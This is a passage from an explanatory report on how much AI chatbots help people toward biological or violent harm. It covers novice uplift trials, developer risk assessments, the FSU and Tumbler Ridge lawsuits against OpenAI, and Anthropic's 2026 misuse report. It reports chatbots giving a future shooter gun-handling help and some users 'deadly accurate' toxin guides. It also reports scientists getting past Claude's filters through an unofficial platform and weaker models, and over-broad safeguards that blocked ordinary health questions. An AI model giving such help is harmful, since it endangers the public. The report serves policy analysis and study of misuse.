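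Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high, though they still got most answers wrong. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI nevertheless beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring about 33% against about 25% for novices with AI. But the experts were not allowed to use AI and worked under time pressure, with only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

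The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. The best model scored 49% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices using AI. Some novices must have either failed to ask for the right help or rejected good answers. Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

AI gave no advantage on one test, a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper describing the underlying method. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because participants only had to read the paper, not search for the method. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, much of the benefit of AI on the other tests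 came from finding and selecting the right public material. Judge Warren feared that Morland's article would give hydrogen bomb designers the same kind of help.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference in this study. Almost 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the participants were answering test questions, not announcing an attack, and the study doesn't show what real users ask for. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere, but it would also mislead a medical student who asked the same question.

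### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

The Active Site trial and Zhang's study used many of the same models, so progress in AI can't explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. The main possible explanation is tacit knowledge. Active Site compares the tests to a driver's manual, which a person can memorise without being able to drive. Participants in both of its groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to keep a sample free of contamination, or what healthy cells look like, better than text can. AI systems that can see and speak have had other problems. One that the Los Alamos researchers tried while preparing their trial frequently told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

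But tacit knowledge explains less than it first appears to. The organisers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group completed it, and it was the task where AI helped most clearly. Assembling DNA depends more on information, because participants have to choose the right fragments and supplies, but the AI group did slightly worse at it. The models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

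A second explanation is that novices can't tell good advice from bad, and that mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% on a test. But if a project requires ten correct decisions and the user never notices an error, the same model gets the user through all ten only 35% of the time. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in many AI biology tests and use technical terms a novice might not know. An expert can also recognise an incomplete answer and ask a better question.

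The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed the result. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's opinion of the help fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

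### Do the trials support the availability argument?

Defenders of the availability argument can fairly cite the Active Site trial. Novices had up to 156 hours with leading models, without the usual filters, but no more of them completed the core tasks than novices who relied on search engines and videos, five of whom succeeded. If the same is true of would-be attackers, blocking novices' questions to mid-2025 models would have prevented very little.

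Zhang's study, however, contradicts the claim that people can get the same help elsewhere. Its internet group could search the public web, from which the models had learned much of their biology, but answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. The information was available, but most novices couldn't find, understand or apply it in the time they had.

The two findings are compatible, because AI can be much more helpful than a search engine and still do little to increase the number of people who complete the work. Most novices fail in the laboratory for other reasons. In that case, the protection against misuse comes from the difficulty of laboratory work. If equipment becomes easier to use, or novices can hire a laboratory to do the hard parts, better information will help more of them succeed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, includes AI-powered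 automated laboratories among its concerns for future models.

### Small samples and old models

People who expect AI to provide more uplift often object that the trials were too small and the models too old. The trials were too small, but a small trial can miss a negative effect on performance as easily as a positive one. The Active Site data are also compatible with AI making novices worse at the core tasks, for example by leading them to seek the wrong materials. The lack of a significant result is not evidence of a large effect that the trials missed.

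The complaint about old models is stronger. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023. In Zhang's study, two years later, AI produced a large and clear improvement on computer-based tasks, but the tasks differed from RAND's, so the two results don't form a proper trend. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A rigorous trial takes months, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

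The same article gives other reasons why a trial might underestimate the effect of AI. People may need months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may need as long to build useful tools around it. It proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading sets of biology test questions cost, and finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal doesn't suit open-weight models, because a trial that finds a problem after release comes too late.

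### Novices or trained people?

Some researchers think the trials have studied the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. A trained microbiologist working with an unfamiliar organism already knows how to keep a sample clean and can recognise a bad answer, so the obstacles that stopped most of Active Site's novices would matter much less.

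Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% for 10,000 malicious novices, and from 10% to 15% for 100 malicious people with training. The novices would produce one extra success and the trained people five, so a trial of novices would miss most of the added risk. But 100,000 malicious novices would produce ten extra successes, so which group adds more risk depends on how many people in each want to do harm. Some experts need no help. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus.

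The Active Site data can't settle whether AI helps people with more biology experience more than others. Hong and colleagues found no sign that it did, but everyone in the trial was close to being a novice, and they could check this only for growing cells. The data also show that novices differ greatly in ability. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, fewer than two people in the internet group would be expected to manage both, but five did. An average can therefore be misleading, because an attack may need only one unusually able person.

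Trials with experts will be harder to run. According to the article for METR, experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. More dangerous research also needs more oversight.

Restrictions aimed at trained people would also affect legitimate researchers, and existing biology safeguards have caught many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change to a system that passes some biology questions to a less capable model. The change cut the number of questions passed on by about 85% in the company's tests, and was mainly meant to stop the system interfering with ordinary health and educational questions.

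### What developers report about newer models

The laboratory trials used no model released after August 2025, so for newer models the main evidence comes from developers and the testers they work with. Developers publish much of it in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. The conclusions in these reports have become more worrying since the trials.

Anthropic ran uplift trials before releasing Claude Opus 4, one of the models later used in the Active Site trial. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help towards biological weapons, and as a precaution it released the model with stricter safeguards. Active Site's novices then gained little from models of the same generation. These findings don't conflict, because a developer's statement that it can't rule out uplift is not a measurement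 of uplift.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risks, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. In June 2026, it placed Claude Mythos 5 between the two, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. The same month, Anthropic judged that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said this was uncertain.

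Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, the most recent of these models. According to MCNAIR's review of that decision, posted on the forum LessWrong, the company already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons, so its assessment focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. They have a good case, because a judgement about what people can do with a model is weaker when few people have been tested using it.

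SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on Zhang's study, tested one of OpenAI's models before its release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although people still had to make up for its limited judgement. The report relies on expert assessment rather than a comparison between randomly chosen groups, so it can't show how much more the experts achieved than they would have with a search engine.

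Google's approach is harder to compare with the trials. In November 2025, Google DeepMind said it had used published research, past cases, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to look for ways Gemini 3 Pro could help someone cause severe harm. It called its estimates of the resulting harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical and empirical data.

The trials' internet-only results are still useful because they show what novices can do without a chatbot, and ordinary search has changed much less than AI. The AI results apply to models from mid-2025 and probably understate how much today's models help, at least with finding, explaining and adapting information. It is less clear how much newer models would change the laboratory results. Active Site's novices gained least from AI when assembling DNA, and the UK AI Security Institute's October findings suggest that models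 still have trouble with DNA design.

The trial results and Anthropic's judgement differ most on people with a little training. About half of Active Site's participants came from biological subjects, which is roughly the basic technical background Anthropic has in mind. The trial detected little benefit to them from 2025 models, but Anthropic now assumes that people like them could gain a great deal. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, and running the same five tasks with current models would test that assumption directly.

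## The Florida State University shooting and ChatGPT's answers

Trials with novices estimate how much AI helps people on average, but courts in Florida have to decide whether it helped one person carry out a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. The gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded five or six other people, depending on the account. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student who had used ChatGPT for months. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that Ikner has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. No court has yet found that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, so most of what follows about its role is allegation.

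### What Ikner allegedly asked

The most detailed account comes from Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, who sued OpenAI in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Her lawyers describe hundreds of conversations, citing chat logs that Florida police obtained. Ikner wrote about loneliness, rejection and depression, and got help with homework, exercise and dating. He also discussed Nazism, political violence and earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. When he uploaded photographs of guns, ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked how deadly gunshot wounds are, how many victims it takes for a school shooting to make national news, and when the FSU student union was busiest. On the day of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the gunman.

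Some of ChatGPT's answers were sensible. For example, it advised Ikner to see a therapist about his depression. But Joshi says it gave its standard suicide-hotline message only twice, although Ikner asked many questions about suicide.

Some of these allegations have better support than others. The complaint quotes several answers at length, and OpenAI has publicly accepted that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions. The claim that he used ChatGPT in a campus car park just before the attack is made on "information and belief", which means the plaintiff thinks it is true but can't yet prove it. The claim that friendly answers emboldened him is a guess about his state of mind, and the logs alone can't confirm it.

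### Florida's accusation and OpenAI's reply

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read the chat logs. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The state demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and reporting crimes to the police.

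OpenAI replied the same day in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026). Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. She called it "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. OpenAI also said that after the shooting it had found an account it believed was the suspect's and had told the police.

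This reply combines the availability argument with the tool argument to answer two different accusations. If Ikner could easily have found the facts elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers made no difference to the attack. If ChatGPT is only a tool, Ikner alone is to blame even if the answers did make a difference. Neither argument deals well with the claim that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, which is why Waters had to deny it separately. A gun manual can't assure a troubled reader that his thinking is sound, but Joshi alleges that ChatGPT did this for Ikner.

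OpenAI had made a similar statement after an explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. An American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, died in a Tesla Cybertruck that blew up outside the Trump hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had responded with information already publicly available on the internet, almost the same availability argument as in its FSU statement. It also said that ChatGPT had warned against harmful or illegal activities, whereas the FSU statement mentions no warnings. OpenAI barely made the tool argument, saying only that it wanted people to use AI tools responsibly.

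OpenAI had already argued in a Georgia defamation case that ChatGPT was "a private drafting tool" and that users were responsible for its output, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024). The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on other grounds.

### The lawsuits and the proposed law

Joshi filed her suit in federal court on 10 May 2026. She accuses OpenAI of negligence, of selling a defective product without adequate warnings, and of "negligent entrustment", which means letting someone use something despite having reason to know that person is dangerous. She is also suing Ikner for battery. Two other women have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according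 to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

Florida's own civil suit, filed on 1 June, is mainly about marketing. The state accuses OpenAI and Altman of promoting ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint also blames them for the FSU shooting, according to FindLaw. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

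Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The FSU case gives little support for that request, because Ikner used a model that was already on the market, and stopping work on new models would not change how existing ones answer questions about guns.

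In September, Uthmeier also proposed a new law to punish corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal may mean that Uthmeier doubts existing law is enough. It may also have been partly political, since he was running for election that November (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

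OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss one of the FSU suits. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply that free speech doesn't protect what the company did.

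As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the request, and prosecutors had announced no charges against OpenAI. A ruling would not settle the facts, because at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a legal case. If the judge rules for Joshi, she will have a chance to prove her claims.

### Did the answers make a difference?

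In a Florida negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct probably contributed to the harm. The availability argument is a natural defence because OpenAI can argue that Ikner would have found the same facts elsewhere and carried out the same attack if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

That defence is strong for the factual answers. Gun makers publish manuals, and any FSU student could guess that a student union is busy at lunchtime. Joshi's complaint also weakens the claim about the shotgun. According to the complaint, Ikner began the attack with a shotgun after ChatGPT explained how to operate it, but the gun didn't fire, and he carried out the killings with a handgun. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT had explained the handgun too, but it was the former service weapon of Ikner's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, so he may have had other ways to learn about it.

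Florida's outside law firm, Keller Postman, answers the availability argument by contrasting ChatGPT, which actively generates material, with "static content available elsewhere on the internet" (*Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). This distinction between assistance and information matters most for the conversations about Ikner's life and beliefs, because he could not have got months of personal, friendly replies from a website. But it is very hard to prove that those replies changed what he did, and the plaintiffs' best evidence concerns the help he could most easily have found elsewhere.

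Joshi also argues that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and passed the conversations to a human reviewer, who could have called the police. The availability argument doesn't answer this claim, because nobody else could have raised the alarm from those conversations. Causation would still be hard to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer had a 50% chance of reading the conversations in time, the police had a 50% chance of acting on a report, and their action had a 40% chance of stopping the attack. The overall chance of preventing it would then have been 10%. On those numbers, OpenAI would win against a plaintiff who had to show that a warning would probably have worked, even though a reporting rule that prevented one attack in ten could be well worth having.

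### One dangerous answer or a pattern?

Joshi argues that "any thinking human" would have concluded from the conversations, taken together, that Ikner was planning to harm people. The table covers each of the main kinds of factual answer separately.

| Subject | Other sources | Innocent people who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| How a gun works | Manuals and videos | Gun owners, novelists, a parent who has found a gun |
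| When a student union is busiest | A few visits | Students, caterers, event organisers |
| Earlier school shootings | News reports and books | Students, journalists, teachers |
| How many victims bring national coverage | News reports, if the reader works out the pattern | A few researchers |

Only the answer about news coverage looks dangerous on its own. It could give someone who wants fame a target number of victims, and hardly anyone else needs it, so refusing to give it would do little harm. The other answers are ordinary unless someone reads them alongside Ikner's despair, his interest in past massacres and his questions about a shooting at his own university. If ChatGPT refused everyone those answers, it would inconvenience many people and rarely stop a killer.

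OpenAI's point that the facts were public doesn't answer the argument about the pattern. The owner of a gun website can't tell that a visitor has also been asking about a student union, but OpenAI had all of Ikner's questions in its records. But search companies hold similar records, and few people expect them to read every user's search history for signs of violence. A chatbot that uses earlier conversations to personalise its replies is somewhat different. Joshi says that, days before the attack, ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. It is reasonable to ask whether such a system could also use its memory to detect danger.

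Recognising a plan is much harder than recalling a fact. After the shooting, Joshi's lawyers picked the alarming exchanges out of hundreds of conversations, which also covered homework and hairstyles. The lawyers suggest remedies including software that estimates a user's intent, a memory that tracks warning signs, and human review. They call these measures feasible but don't estimate how often the measures would be wrong.

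False alarms would be common because attackers are so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a shooting. An excellent detector flags nine of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. That would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning a shooting. Reporting every flagged user to the police would be intolerable. But a trained person could review 10,000 accounts, and the chatbot could meanwhile become more cautious with those users.

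The rarity of attackers also matters for foreseeability, the legal question of whether the company should have expected the harm. OpenAI could foresee that some user would someday seek help with a shooting, and it says it works to detect harmful intent. Its defence is that it couldn't foresee this attack by this user. Joshi's best response is to point to the questions Ikner asked on the day of the shooting, when he had already discussed guns and asked about an attack at FSU. But anyone alerted by those questions would also have had the least time to step in.

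### Speech or product

The maker of a defective product has much less First Amendment protection than a publisher of true information, and can be liable even if it was not careless. Each side therefore has good reason to argue over whether a chatbot's answer is speech or part of a product.

Joshi's lawyers point out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product, advertises it widely and supplies uniform copies to the public. That describes the app well but not its answers, which differ from user to user. The lawsuit depends on the claim that some answers fitted Ikner's plans.

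The lawyers also expect OpenAI to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. They argue that ChatGPT composes its answers itself. OpenAI's Section 230 defense would be strongest where ChatGPT only repeated a web page and weakest where it tailored its advice to Ikner. The company therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to stress that the facts came from public sources.

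A federal judge in another part of Florida considered these questions in 2025, in a case about a teenager who killed himself after using Character.AI, an app with chatbot characters. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the mother's claims on free-speech grounds. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* explains that the developer argued it could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Conway agreed that it could, but was not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) notes that she rejected the free-speech defence only "for now". She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

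Conway's ruling doesn't bind the court in Tallahassee. If the court followed her distinction, though, it would split Joshi's case into a design claim, that OpenAI failed to build a way to alert a human reviewer, and a content claim, that ChatGPT should not have explained how a gun works. A court that allowed the content claim would have to say how ChatGPT's answer differs from a gun manual.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in the Character.AI case, FIRE, a free-speech group that was not a party to the case, notes that lawsuits for damages can threaten free speech just as regulation can. That danger is real here, because a company that had to pay damages for accurate answers about guns would be safest refusing every question about them, including a parent's question about making one safe. A duty to act on clear signs of intent would not affect most of those answers.

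### Could OpenAI be an accomplice?

Uthmeier compares ChatGPT with a person but leaves out what that person would have to know and intend to be guilty. In Florida, an accomplice must intend the crime to happen. Someone who explained to Ikner how a shotgun works without suspecting anything would not be guilty of murder. The case would be stronger against a friend who had heard about his despair, his interest in massacres and his questions about FSU, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the friend intended the attack to happen.

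ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove intent by OpenAI or its staff. That looks very difficult, since Joshi's own complaint is that no human reviewed the conversations. The federal law on bomb-making information, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), doesn't cover ordinary guns. The murder-manual case, *Rice v. Paladin*, is a poor precedent because the publisher had conceded intent. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court decided that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to keep the group off their services. The Court was interpreting a federal terrorism law, but a Florida court might well find its reasoning persuasive.

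Uthmeier's proposed law could avoid this problem if it punished a company for its chatbot's part in a crime without requiring any employee to have a guilty mind. But if companies had to pay whenever a criminal found their answers useful, they would have little reason to answer any sensitive question. Requiring them to pay only when they ignored clear warnings would give them a reason to look for such warnings.

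### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

Other lawsuits are about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, when 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier, for "gun violence activity and planning" according to one lawsuit. The company shut the account but didn't tell the police. She opened a second one, which OpenAI says it didn't discover until after the shooting. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities.

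The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI says that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs accuse, took no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in it. The victims and their families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting.

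On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss these suits as well. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denies having the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, which California's highest court established in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case. OpenAI has a point, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while most ChatGPT conversations have no human reader. The comparison is closer if the company's own specialists read a conversation and decided that the danger was real. OpenAI already says that it notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others.

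OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If so, the refusals didn't prevent the attack, but their number might have been a reason to review the account. Some of the refused prompts could have been about violent stories rather than real plans. Outsiders may soon be able to check, because a judge has refused to keep the conversations sealed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

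An AI company can warn the police about a user instead of withholding information. This can work even when every fact is in a library, because the warning concerns the person, and it leaves other users free to ask the same questions. The main drawbacks are the loss of privacy and false alarms. An innocent novelist may get a visit from the police, and a depressed teenager may stop confiding in anyone. A rule could limit these harms by requiring a report only when trained staff have read the conversation and found a credible threat of violence.

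Such a rule would also need to protect companies that look for threats. Otherwise, like section 842(p), it would discourage them from reviewing conversations. OpenAI can argue that it knew nothing in the FSU case, but not in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its own systems flagged the account. Even a well-designed reporting rule would apply only to services that a company runs itself, not to open-weight models on users' own computers.

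## Real requests about poisons and pathogens to ChatGPT and Claude

The FSU and Tumbler Ridge lawsuits each concern one user, but two disclosures in 2026 showed more broadly what people ask chatbots about poisons and diseases. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported how OpenAI had dealt with hundreds of ChatGPT users, and in September Anthropic described scientists who had used Claude for research that could be used to develop medicines or weapons.

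### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

The *Journal* reported that since the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of the main AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions were about poisons. Others were about making pathogens spread through the air or creating a vaccine-resistant measles virus, according to Digi.no's Norwegian account of the investigation, *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026).

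Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow some of them. But 이 (2026) adds in the South Korean report *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* that not everyone who asked got equally detailed answers, and that the number who did is not public.

Accurate instructions are dangerous, but they may not add to what people could already find. The experts checked whether the answers were right, and the published accounts include no comparison with what the same users could have found in a library. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. His example is a report that members of the armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. A good book on off-road riding would probably have helped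 them just as much.

That comparison works less well for someone who needs a correct method in simple language. A chatbot that picks a sound recipe from the many published ones and explains it at high-school level has helped with two of the four steps between a document and a harmful act. The Active Site trial found that chatbots gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, but this offers only limited reassurance because the trial tested skills for building a virus, and some poisons take less skill to make.

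In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke as saying the company was less concerned about completely new biological threats than about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". Such knowledge can still be hard for novices to acquire.

#### What OpenAI did about the users

OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't notify the authorities, and US law didn't require it to. It told the *Journal* that it refers credible, real dangers to the police, that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

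In one exchange, ChatGPT gave a detailed guide to making a highly toxic substance to a user who then expressed a wish to kill their parents. Reportedly, nobody has established whether users like this were preparing crimes or testing the system. ChatGPT apparently had only the question when it answered, so a rule that applies only after a user states a motive would not have prevented the answer. Banning the account afterwards also leaves the user with the guide. A trained reviewer should at least have considered calling the police about a threat to two identifiable people. OpenAI may have done so and decided that the threat wasn't credible, but the published accounts don't give its reasoning.

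In May 2026, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to give the government evidence of dangerous threats. Companies would have less discretion over whether to report them.

The *Journal* also reported on disagreements inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the company rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

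Hundreds of users are roughly one in a million of ChatGPT's users. That is too few to show that dangerous requests are common, but the figure includes only the users OpenAI noticed.

### Five research projects on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology section describes five research projects, which Anthropic chose because they were notable rather than typical. In each, people had got round the company's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

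| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus, which can cause months of pain | Vaccines and treatments | A virus that spreads more easily or does more damage | A filter blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit papers from the research |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic | A strain that spreads between people | Older models helped with planning and data analysis |
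| How viruses in the smallpox family disable immune defences | Weakened viruses | Stronger viruses | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Helped, with little interference from the filter |
| Redesigned toxins | New therapies | New toxic agents | Helped, with little interference from the filter |

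Press reports made the safeguards sound more successful than they were. The headlines of Volz's *New York Times* story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and the Associated Press story published by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, both use the word "blocked". That word fits the first response in the chikungunya case, but in the other four cases Claude gave the scientists some help before Anthropic banned the accounts.

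In the chikungunya case, the scientists reached Claude through an unofficial platform that served dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the platform began using a competitor's model for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Defenders of the availability argument predict that people will turn to another source when one refuses. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which model the platform used or whether it answered the questions. The platform also went to considerable trouble to keep its access to Claude for other work, which suggests that its customers did not regard the models as interchangeable.

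In the bird flu case, filters on Anthropic's stronger Claude models block this kind of research, so the scientist instead exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. The company has an interest in concluding that its filters worked, but its estimate fits the known limits of these older models. The case illustrates how a restriction can reduce the quality of help without stopping a project.

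Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company didn't say how many.

### Why the company could not establish intent

The people behind the five projects are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". The company was worried by the combination of the experiments and a plan to carry them out at a military research institute.

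Vaccine work and weapons work can look alike because both often begin by asking which genes make a virus dangerous. A scientist needs to know this to weaken the virus, as does someone who wants to strengthen it. The smallpox-family project has been interpreted both ways. Gounder says the aim was to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences, while Anthropic says the application proposed to delete a gene and confirm that this made the virus less harmful to mice.

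Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, doesn't think the research was suspicious in itself. All the pathogens occur naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health there, and the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. A chatbot conversation contains little of the information he would use to judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme: the scientist's publications, the institution, the source of funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

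Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before their release, was much more certain. He called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence doesn't establish this, and it better supports Koblentz's view.

#### What secrecy proves

The scientists' efforts to hide are weaker evidence against them than they seem. Koblentz notes that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but can equally mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers. Another expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

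By banning whole countries, Anthropic made one of its best warning signs, scientists concealing who they are, much less informative. In a hypothetical example, one of 35 projects serves a weapons programme, and its scientists conceal their identities. In a banned country, honest scientists must do the same to use Claude. If those on 90% of the other 34 projects do so, discovering concealment raises the chance that a project is the dangerous one from 2.9% to only 3.2%. In a country with open access, perhaps 5% would hide, and the same discovery would raise the chance to 37%.

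#### The difficulty for the tool argument

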